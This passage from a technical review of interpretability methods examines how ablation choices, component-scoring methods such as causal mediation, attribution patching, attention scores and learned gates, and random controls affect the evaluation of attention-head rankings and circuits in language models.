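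- whether to ablate nodes (whole components), edges or complete paths through the model;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly studied a published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found it had mean-ablated everything outside it and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in a different way.

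| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (a clear difference for nodes, not statistically significant for edges) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

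Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Edge ablation at the specified token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis about the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%.

The choice in the last row of the table can change the score substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 137.5%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can dominate the second calculation. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of percent.

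They found similar problems with a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. The circuit scored significantly better when ablated edges were replaced with mean values than with resampled ones.

The circuit can depend on how components are removed, even in a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program and whose true circuit should be beyond dispute. One edge in this model transmits only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input. Earlier work tested three search methods that used resampling, but compared their results with the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit required under resampling, all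 three gave perfect results.

A ranking computed with one kind of ablation may do worse in a test that uses another, even if it is accurate for the first kind. Miller and colleagues measured single circuits in fairly small models, not areas under curves. But CPR and CMD are averages of faithfulness scores, so they are also sensitive to the choice of ablation.

### A shifted score or a changed order

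A change in the scores matters little if it affects every ranking in a study equally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ablated circuits from two gradient-based methods, first with zeros and then with means. The average necessity score, which measures how much accuracy the model loses, rose from 0.56 to 0.59 for the first method and from 0.11 to 0.14 for the second. The first method scored higher under both ablations, and the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks.

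*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores rankings by how well they find backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on which of four replacements the experimenters used. The paper's own method scored between 0.94 and 0.97, beating this baseline under all four. But the choice of replacement alone changed the baseline's score by up to 0.15. A researcher who compared a new score under mean ablation with a published score under zero ablation could mistake a gap of that size for progress.

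Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also found a stable order. In 12 models, removing "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, did more damage to learning from examples in the prompt than removing induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, repeated the test with zeros and with the outputs of other randomly chosen heads, and describe their findings as robust. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the choice of replacement values made no difference. The prompts taught a model to add one to every sum, and ablating the relevant heads with zeros, means or prompt-specific values always returned it to ordinary addition.

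The order does not always hold, however. In Li and Janson's measurements, zero and counterfactual ablation have a correlation of 0.590, so the two would rank many components differently. The disagreement is sharper in a small study on an online forum, which looked for the head behind one feature, a pattern of activity in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated phrases. Zero-ablating head 3 in layer 12 lowered the feature's activity by 57%, the largest effect of any head listed. Mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%, and the largest effect then came from head 2, which raised it by 14% when mean-ablated. The study covers one layer of one model and measures a feature rather than task performance, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

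Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the choice of replacement can change which of two equally large circuits scores higher. Results can also depend on whether a test keeps or removes the chosen components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used zero ablation as an additional check on heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. For several languages, keeping only a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" gave the highest accuracy, but removing that group did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

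But a finding that is statistically significant under one ablation and not under another does not prove that their effects differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the ablations directly in such a case and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had damaged the circuits so badly, and mean ablation had produced such small effects, that there was little to compare. A claim about which ranking is better can be checked directly by repeating the curves with a second replacement and seeing whether the same ranking still does better.

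### What a paper needs to state

Papers that use mean ablation compute the mean in different ways. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* averages over 96 prompts and all positions together, which removes information about position that a separate average for each position would keep. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered versions of the prompts. If prompts differ in length and only one reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In zero and optimal ablation, they also do not ablate the padding token at the start, because it is the same in every prompt.

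To make a curve reproducible, a paper should state:

- the exact model, the components removed, and the point in the computation where the replacement happens;
- the replacement value and the prompts behind it, including how many there were and whether the average was separate for each position;
- for resampling, how the experimenters chose the other prompt, how many they drew, and whether every ranking faced the same draws;
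- for optimal ablation, the loss, the training prompts, and whether the constants were fitted again after each removal;
- which token positions the ablation covered;
- the shares of components at which the experimenters measured performance, the performance measure, and the order of averaging and dividing;
- the random seeds and software versions.

Huang's published code includes automatic tests, which check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's entries and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off. When Huang reran all three experimental set-ups, the result files were identical to the originals except for the time stamps.

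## How do causal mediation, gradients and attention weights rank components?

Researchers need a score for each component before they can remove components in order of importance. Causal mediation scores components by changing one at a time and measuring the model's output. Gradient methods estimate the results of those experiments without running them all. Attention-based scores take much less computation, but they record only where a head attends and leave out what it does with the information.

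### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis comes from causal inference. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the same reasoning to language models. A change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron or an attention head is the mediator, and the model's prediction is the outcome.

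To study gender bias, they divided the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that" by the probability of "she". They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and calculated the ratio again. The first two rows of the table give their figures. The third row is an invented example of what might happen if the model read the nurse sentence but one component had its activation from the man sentence.

| Run | "he" | "she" | Ratio | Effect |
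|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse sentence | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | – |
| Man sentence | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | Total effect: 92.6 |
| Nurse sentence, one component from the man sentence | 5.6% | 20.0% | 0.28 | Indirect effect: 1.0 |

Each effect is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. An indirect effect of 1.0 therefore means that the component doubled the ratio on its own. For component $h$, the average indirect effect is

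$$\text{IE}_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{y(x;\,a_h(x'))}{y(x)} - 1\right]$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the changed prompt and $y(x)$ is the ratio on the original prompt. The term $y(x;\,a_h(x'))$ is the ratio when the model reads $x$ but component $h$ has its activation from $x'$. Ranking the components by this average gives an order of removal.

The size of an indirect effect depends on the output measure. In the example, the component accounts for about 1% of the total effect, but on a logarithmic scale it would account for about 15%. Both scales rank components in the same order on a single prompt, but their averages over many prompts may rank them differently, because prompts with a very low starting ratio can dominate the average of ratios. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures and report that their findings held.

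In later studies, researchers often start with a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted version that lacks the necessary information. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one head's clean activation and measure how far the correct answer recovers. This is the restoring form of activation patching. For example, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the prompt contains ten example pairs, such as words and their antonyms. Shuffling the second words corrupts the prompt, because the pairs no longer match. A head scores highly if its clean output helps the model give the right answer despite the shuffled examples.

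Studies also differ in what they patch. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights with those from the other prompt, so the vectors being weighted still came from the original prompt. Yang and colleagues copied the head's whole output. If a head attends to the same positions on both prompts but the content there differs, only patching the whole output could have an effect.

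Patching takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own forward pass, on top of the two that supply the clean and corrupted activations. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so patching each one individually takes 5,122 forward passes per pair of prompts. Vig and colleagues also built sets of heads greedily, repeatedly adding the head that most increased the joint effect. Choosing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 patched runs per prompt, compared with 144 to test each head once. Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144.

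The quality of the scores depends on the prompt pairs. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" both call for a pronoun or a noun next, so a head that detects this may have the same activation in both runs. Its indirect effect would then be zero, even if the model could not finish the sentence without it. Suitable pairs are also hard to construct for open-ended tasks. Nam and colleagues point out that two problems from the same mathematics collection may have too little in common for a shared template. They describe causal mediation as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that the heads it finds are usually relevant but it misses others.

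### Restoring a head and removing one

A restoring score measures how much one head helps when the rest of the model is processing the wrong information. A deletion curve starts from a normal run, so the two can disagree even when both are measured correctly.

Suppose two heads both supply the answer, and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so both get the highest possible score. But removing one head from a clean run has no effect, and accuracy falls only when both are removed. If the model instead needs both heads, restoring just one has no effect, so both score zero, even though removing either one causes the model to fail.

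The patching score and the deletion curve may also use different replacement values. A ranking from patching can therefore do badly on the curve even if the patching scores are accurate for the replacement values they used.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching replaces the many separate interventions with an estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure $m$ changes when a component's activation $a_h$ changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full difference between the two activations gives

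$$\text{IE}_h \approx \left(a_h^{\text{corr}} - a_h^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run. The formula estimates the effect of putting the corrupted activation into that run. It is a first-order Taylor approximation, which means that it treats the response as a straight line. To score an edge, researchers use the activation difference of the sending component and the gradient at the input of the receiving one.

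This method is fast because it needs only two forward passes to get both sets of activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for all components. Michel and colleagues' pruning score works on the same principle, with zero in place of the corrupted activation.

The straight line is a poor guide where the response bends. Suppose that $m$ rises by 1 when a head's activation rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. The head's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers $m$ by 1. The estimates depend on where the experimenter takes the gradient:

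| Gradient taken at | Gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted activation, 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Five points in between (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7), averaged | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| True change | – | −1 |

The clean gradient assigns the head no importance, while the corrupted gradient assigns it three times its actual importance. Published methods differ in where they take the gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that uses the clean gradient, whereas *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes an approximation around the corrupted activation.

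Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from those of the clean run. In the clean run itself, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Attribution patching with the clean gradient therefore gives every component a score of zero, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out.

The paper's remedy, which appears in the third row of the table, is to use integrated gradients. The experimenter blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, takes a gradient for each blend and averages them:

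$$\text{IE}_h \approx \left(a_h^{\text{corr}} - a_h^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}\right|_{\text{blend } i}$$

If the component affects the output anywhere between the two inputs, some point on the path has a non-zero gradient, but an average over only a few blends may miss it. The result is also an approximation in a real model because blending the inputs does not move each head's activation along a straight line. Mueller and colleagues describe blending the activations instead, which needs a separate set of blends for each layer rather than one set for the whole model.

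Several other methods try to correct the estimate:

- *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path between the two inputs with one that adapts to the gradients, so that fewer of the points fall in flat regions.
- Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses, replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer. It needs a single backward pass.
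- *When Attribution Patching Lies* scores all heads cheaply, flags those whose estimates look unreliable, and adds a second-order term for the flagged heads only. This term accounts for how the gradient itself changes. It would not help in the invented example, where the second derivative is zero at both activations.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to overlook important components. They changed the method to address both and provided a way to bound the probability that it still misses something. That bound matters for a deletion curve because a component the method misses may not be removed until late in the test.

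Attribution patching and its integrated version need a matching corrupted prompt, a limitation they share with the experiments they imitate. The choice of $m$ also matters. *Beyond Patching* notes that scoring edges by KL divergence optimises for the measure that researchers typically use to judge the resulting circuits. A good result may partly reflect the use of the same measure for both scoring and judging.

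### Attention weights

Scores based on attention weights take the least computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. Researchers use them most often to find retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt. They hide a relevant passage in a long text, ask the model a question about the passage and check which heads attend to it.

An attention-mass score measures how much of a head's attention goes to this evidence. The version in *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) divides the head's average attention to the evidence by its average attention to the whole document, then multiplies the result by a weight that falls to zero for a head that attends equally to everything. The calculation needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

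A stricter score, from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, looks for copying. At each step of the answer, a head earns a point if the token that receives most of its attention lies in the evidence and is the same as the token the model generates:

$$\text{copy}_t = \mathbf{1}[\,j^* \in E\,]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,x_{j^*} = y_t\,]$$

Here $E$ is the set of evidence positions, $j^*$ is the position with the highest attention weight, $x_{j^*}$ is the token there and $y_t$ is the generated token. The brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

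This works when the answer appears word for word in the evidence and the head copies it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also tried it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that requires the model to understand the passage, not just match words. The best head averaged 0.97 on ordinary copying tasks but 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule, because a head can use the right passage without attending to the token the model is about to generate.

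Neither score includes what the head writes into the residual stream. Two heads with identical attention weights get identical scores, even if one promotes the right answer and the other has no effect on it.

### What a head writes

Gema and colleagues' own method, LOCOS (short for logit-contribution scoring), measures this output. For each position $j$ in the text, it calculates how much the head's output from that position raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

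$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \cdot u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$, $v_j$ is the vector it collects there, and $W_O$ maps that vector into the stream. The vector $u_y$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of $y$.

They illustrate the difference with a question whose answer is "Yuki", where two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower". The first head gives these words an attention weight of 0.30, but its output has almost no effect on the logit for "Yuki". The second gives them a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit. Attention mass ranks the first head higher, while LOCOS ranks the second higher. The copy score gives neither head a point, because "Eiffel Tower" is not "Yuki".

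The final score compares the evidence with the rest of the text, which contains $N$ tokens in all:

$$S = \sum_{j \in E}\phi_j - \frac{|E|}{N-|E|}\sum_{j \notin E}\phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the evidence. In Gema and colleagues' illustrative example, 12 evidence tokens in a text of 3,000 contribute 4.7 to the logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. Most of this head's support for the answer therefore comes from outside the evidence. A high score means that the evidence contributes much more per token than the rest of the text, but ablating the head would remove both contributions.

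LOCOS needs one run per question and no corrupted prompt, but it uses only questions that the model answers well enough. It resembles a gradient method that follows only the direct path from the head's output to the final logits. Its score therefore doesn't capture how later heads can amplify or cancel that output, or how later MLPs can turn it into something useful for the answer.

Gema and colleagues compared it with activation patching on two models. The two methods shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Part of the disagreement may come from heads that duplicate one another's work, since patching a single head can understate its role. It could also come from early heads whose output later layers change or discard. A perturbation test would therefore remove different heads first depending on which method ranked them.

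### Learned gates

Nam and colleagues' causal head gating scores all heads together. It gives each head a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the head's output before the output projection. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ more probable. The second contains $\sigma^{-1}$, which rises as a gate opens and has limits that stop it from dominating. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them shut.

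Without the push, a gate might stay open because the head helps, or because the head makes no difference and nothing closes the gate. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from that point twice, once with a push towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once with a push towards 0 (giving $G^-$).

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
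| Facilitating (helps the task) | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering (harms the task) | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

Separating harmful heads from irrelevant ones is useful for a deletion test, because a ranking that treats both as unimportant cannot predict that removing some of them will improve performance. The method also works on any text with a known continuation, so it needs no prompt pairs.

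However, the scores varied between training runs when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax tasks in at least one run, but only 1.4% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues suggest that several different sets of heads can do the same task, so each run may find a different set. A ranking from a single run would therefore partly reflect the seed. When they compared their method with causal mediation, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs. The heads that mediation had identified scored significantly higher than the rest.

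Closing a gate amounts to zero ablation, so the zero value may cause some of the damage that the score measures. The gates also do not show what a head contributes. On the antonym task, heads that identify the task from the examples and heads that produce the antonym could both receive high scores. To separate them, Nam and colleagues also train gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. For instance, one version gives the model examples and the other gives it written instructions.

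### What the scores cost

The table compares the compute each method needs per prompt, or per pair of prompts, for a model with $n$ heads in $L$ layers. The last column is for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, with $s = 5$ blends for integrated gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $n + 2$ | 0 | 1,026 forward |
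| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | $s + 2$ | $s$ | 7 forward, 5 backward |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | $sL + 2$ | $sL$ | 162 forward, 160 backward |
| Attention mass, copy score, LOCOS | 1 | 0 | 1 forward |

For the copy score and LOCOS, one forward pass means one run in which the model generates its answer. Learned gates do not fit the table because the compute they need depends on the number of training steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Nam and colleagues report that training the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

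### When "causal mediation" means a change in attention

The number of forward passes a method uses can show that it does not do what its name suggests. *MULTATTNATTRIB* looks for attention heads that point to the evidence behind an answer in documents with text and images. It reports scoring these heads by causal mediation analysis, using two forward passes per question. But the model has 1,536 heads, so patching each of them would take 1,538 passes.

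The first pass uses the original document. For the second, the experimenters replace the evidence with material of the same size from another document. The score for a head is

$$\text{score}_h = w_h\left[\bar{\alpha}_h^{\text{clean}}(E) - \bar{\alpha}_h^{\text{corr}}(E)\right]$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_h(E)$ is the head's average attention to the evidence positions and $w_h$ is the weight that penalises evenly spread attention. *MULTATTNATTRIB* calls the difference in brackets the indirect effect. But the procedure does not patch any head, and it does not measure the model's output.

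The score measures a causal effect, since changing the document changed the head's attention. But it covers only the step from the input to the head, while an indirect effect also includes the step from the head to the output. In the drug example, this would be like counting how many patients took aspirin without checking whether it affected their illness. A head's attention could change strongly in response to the evidence even if later layers did not use its output.

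This may not matter for the paper's purpose, which is to locate evidence using the selected heads' attention. On text questions, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.596, compared with 0.485 for prompting the same model to name its sources. The result shows that the heads' attention is good at locating evidence, but not that the model needs those heads to answer, so their scores should count as attention-based in a comparison of rankings.

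## What should a ranking be compared with?

The area under a ranking's perturbation curve should be compared with the areas that other removal orders produce in the same model, because the area also depends on the model, the task and the kind of ablation. In the five-head example, random removal gave an area of 43, so a ranking with an area of 40 would be barely better than chance. In a more fragile model, random removal might give an area of 20, and an area of 40 would then be worse than chance.

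### The shape of the random curve

Suppose that removing component $i$ always lowers performance by $w_i$, whatever else has gone. In a random order, each component has a probability of $k$ of being in the first share $k$ to go. The expected loss at that point is $k$ times the sum of all the $w_i$, and this sum is the total loss $a(0) - a(1)$. The average random curve is therefore a straight line:

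$$\mathbb{E}[a(k)] = a(0) - k\,[a(0) - a(1)]$$

If we rescale performance so that the intact model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0, the area under this line is 0.5.

The line describes the average over many random orders, and the curve for a single order can be very different. If all of the performance depended on one head, each curve would drop from 1 to 0 when that head was removed. The area under the curve for one random order could then be anything between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The average of five such areas would still have a standard deviation of 0.13.

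The average curve bends when the damage from one removal depends on earlier removals. Suppose that a task depends on four particular heads in a model with many heads, and that a share $k$ of all the heads is removed at random. If the task requires all four, the model can still do it with a probability of about $(1-k)^4$, and the area is 0.2. If any one of the four is enough, the probability is about $1-k^4$, and the area is 0.8. A ranking with a normalised area of 0.3 would be worse than chance in the first case and much better than chance in the second.

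Real curves can bend sharply. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven rankings of "neuron rows" in five language models. A neuron row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a layer, and setting these weights to zero removes that number. Removing 30% of the rows of Llama-3.1-8B at random reduced its average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67.1% to 31.6%. A straight line from 67.1% down to about 28%, the floor for a ruined model, would have predicted about 55%.

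A normalised area of 0.5 does not reliably represent chance, so researchers have to measure the random curve. They can then subtract it from the ranking's curve, as the 17-model study of attention heads did.

### Choosing a control

Random removal is one of several controls. Each holds some properties of the removed components fixed, and so rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Question it leaves open |
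|---|---|---|
| Random orders of all components | Removing components in any order lowers performance this fast | Does the ranking only pick out important layers? |
| Random sets of the same size | Any set of this size does as much damage | The same, and how the rest of the curve looks |
| Random sets with the same number from each layer | The damage comes from the choice of layers | Do the components share another property, such as a large output? |
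| Lowest-scoring head in the same layer | The damage comes from the choice of layers | Do the top heads matter more than typical heads? |
| The reversed ranking | The order makes no difference | Is the ranking right at the top, at the bottom, or at both ends? |

Matching by layer matters because an early component's output affects every later layer. A ranking that listed early layers first might beat random removal even if it contained no information about individual heads. Eswar and colleagues' figures show how much of a ranking's apparent success can come from its choice of layers. They removed the 30% of rows that each ranking placed last, so lower perplexity indicates a better ranking. The intact Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6.

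| Rows removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random rows | 762,286 |
| Lowest-ranked by relevance propagation | 830 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as relevance propagation | 459 |
| Lowest-ranked by integrated gradients | 98 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 |

Relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's relevance back from layer to layer, looks about 900 times better than random removal, but its advantage at this end of the ranking came from choosing the right layers. Random rows from the same layers did less damage than the rows it chose. Integrated gradients also chose better rows within the layers than random selection did, with a perplexity about a thirteenth of its layer-matched control's.

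Yang and colleagues used the lowest-scoring head in the same layer as the control in their test of abstract reasoning. This keeps the layers fixed, but it is a weaker comparison than a random head from that layer. A gap between the two curves could arise because perturbing the lowest-scoring heads has unusually little effect, even if the heads at the top of the ranking are ordinary.

The reversed ranking has a similar weakness. Eswar and colleagues subtract the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows from the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked ones. They argue that the general disruption from zeroing so many rows cancels out, because both removals are the same size. The subtraction does cancel that disruption, but a positive difference does not show that both ends of the ranking are right. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking rows by average weight size gave a difference of about 980,000,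 but removing the lowest-ranked rows still raised perplexity to 1.05 million, higher than removing random rows did.

A repeatable ranking also needs a control. Eswar and colleagues computed each method's ranking once from 8 text samples and again from 128. For Wanda, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9998, yet removing the rows Wanda ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 360,083. Integrated gradients had a lower correlation, 0.965, but a perplexity of only 98.

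### How many random orders are enough?

The control is noisy when it uses only a few random orders. Eswar and colleagues included a ranking with random scores, averaged over three seeds. For such a ranking, the two removal orders should do equal damage on average. But in Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 2.09 million after removing the "most important" 30% of the rows and 7.19 million after removing the "least important" 30%, a difference that would wrongly suggest that random scores rank rows backwards.

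These figures describe one point on the curve rather than the area under it, but the difference had the wrong sign in four of the five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two random orders gave perplexities of 101 and 5,647 with only 5% of the rows removed.

Noise on this scale affects some comparisons more than others. In Qwen3-8B, Wanda's difference was −9.8 million and the random ranking's was −5.1 million, so chance could account for much of Wanda's apparently backwards result. For integrated gradients, the two perplexities were 229 and 26.8 million, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000, compared with 3.4 for the random ranking. Ratios, or differences on a logarithmic scale, are easier to interpret here because a few enormous perplexities can dominate a plain difference.

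To say how surprising a result is, researchers can compare it with many random draws and calculate a Monte Carlo $p$-value:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of random draws and $k$ is the number of those draws that do at least as well as the tested ranking (not the share of components removed). The formula counts the tested ranking as one more draw. If that ranking were no better than random, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

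The number of random orders therefore limits how small the $p$-value can be. With five orders, it cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the ranking beats all of them by a wide margin. A value of 0.05 needs at least 19 orders, and 0.01 needs at least 99.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked which heads make a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers to everyday reasoning questions resemble people's answers. Some heads responded mainly to a question's abstract structure and others to its particular content. Removing the content heads reduced the resemblance quickly, while removing the abstraction heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The random comparison used five selections for each number of heads removed.

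With five selections, a rank-based test at any one number of heads could not reach significance. Studdiford and Lupyan instead fitted a regression to the whole curves. This uses more of the data, but neighbouring points on a curve are not independent, since the top ten heads include the top nine. Their more persuasive evidence comes from repeating the test across 15 models, where removing the content heads did more damage than removing either of the other groups.

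Comparing a ranking with more random orders does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. A ranking could beat a thousand random orders on 20 questions and do worse on the next 20. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the questions, and check for it by choosing heads on one set of questions and testing them on another.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

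Huang combined these checks in a study of GPT-2 small. The main task was copying. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to continue with the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them.

Huang measured the effect of every head twice, once with the faulty code, which zeroes numbers after the output projection instead of before it, and once with a corrected version. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five lists had no heads in common. Random controls alone would not reveal this mistake, because the same faulty code would score both the chosen heads and the random ones.

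Accuracy was also a poor measure of the damage. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so small effects would hardly change its score. In a second task, addition, it got 0% of the sums right, so its accuracy could not fall any further. Huang therefore measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

On the new copying examples, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. Huang compared this average with the averages for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and for 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but contained none of the chosen heads. None of these sets had as large an average drop, so $p$ was 0.001 in both comparisons, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

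Huang had already measured the effect of removing each head separately, so the thousand random sets required only averaging different groups of five, with no extra runs of the model. This tests the average effect of single removals, not the effect of removing all five heads together. A perturbation curve removes heads cumulatively, so every random order needs its own runs. A thousand orders with 20 measurements each would take 20,000 evaluations of the model.

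Huang then asked whether the heads served copying in particular. The test subtracts the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the chosen heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Same, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Same, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
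| Same, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| $p$-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, the difference of 0.139 nats implies that the chosen heads had an effect of 0.273 nats on addition, two thirds of their effect on copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had an equal or larger difference, which gives a $p$-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the advantage on copying remained, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274. Much of the damage in GPT-2 small may therefore be general rather than specific to copying.

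In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the same procedure found heads that affected copying far more than addition, so it can evidently detect task-specific heads when a model has them. Addition is an awkward comparison task, however, because neither model could do any of the sums. A lower log-probability for the right answer therefore shows that the output changed, but not that the model lost an ability to add.

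### Damage to one task or to many

Huang's last test is a simple case of cross-task ablation, in which researchers remove the heads that rank highest for task A and measure performance on task B. The damage is task-specific if only performance on task A falls, and general if performance falls on many unrelated tasks. Comparing with random removal on a single task cannot distinguish the two, because removing heads that every task needs would also do more damage than removing random heads.

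Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied a small transformer that predicts the next step of formal proofs, some of which need one logical rule and others several. Sheng and Fu identified components that belonged to the circuit for a multi-rule proof but not to the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Removing these components lowered accuracy on the multi-rule proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule ones.

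An obvious alternative explanation for this result is that multi-rule proofs are harder and might suffer first from any damage. One way to test this would be to remove the same number of random components and see whether multi-rule proofs again suffer more. Another would be to look for components whose removal harms the easier task but spares the harder one.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a less clear-cut case. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied classification, where the model names the objects in an image, and object localisation, where it gives the coordinates of a box around one object. For each task, they ranked the heads by causal mediation, erasing the object from the image in the corrupted run.

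The two tasks shared only one or two of their top ten heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they shared 20 of their top 50. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this overlap limited, but overlap should also be compared with chance. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share only two or three. Overlap also depends on how the heads are selected. Sheng and Fu found high overlap between two models' top heads when they broke ties by a fixed rule, and much lower overlap when they broke ties at random.

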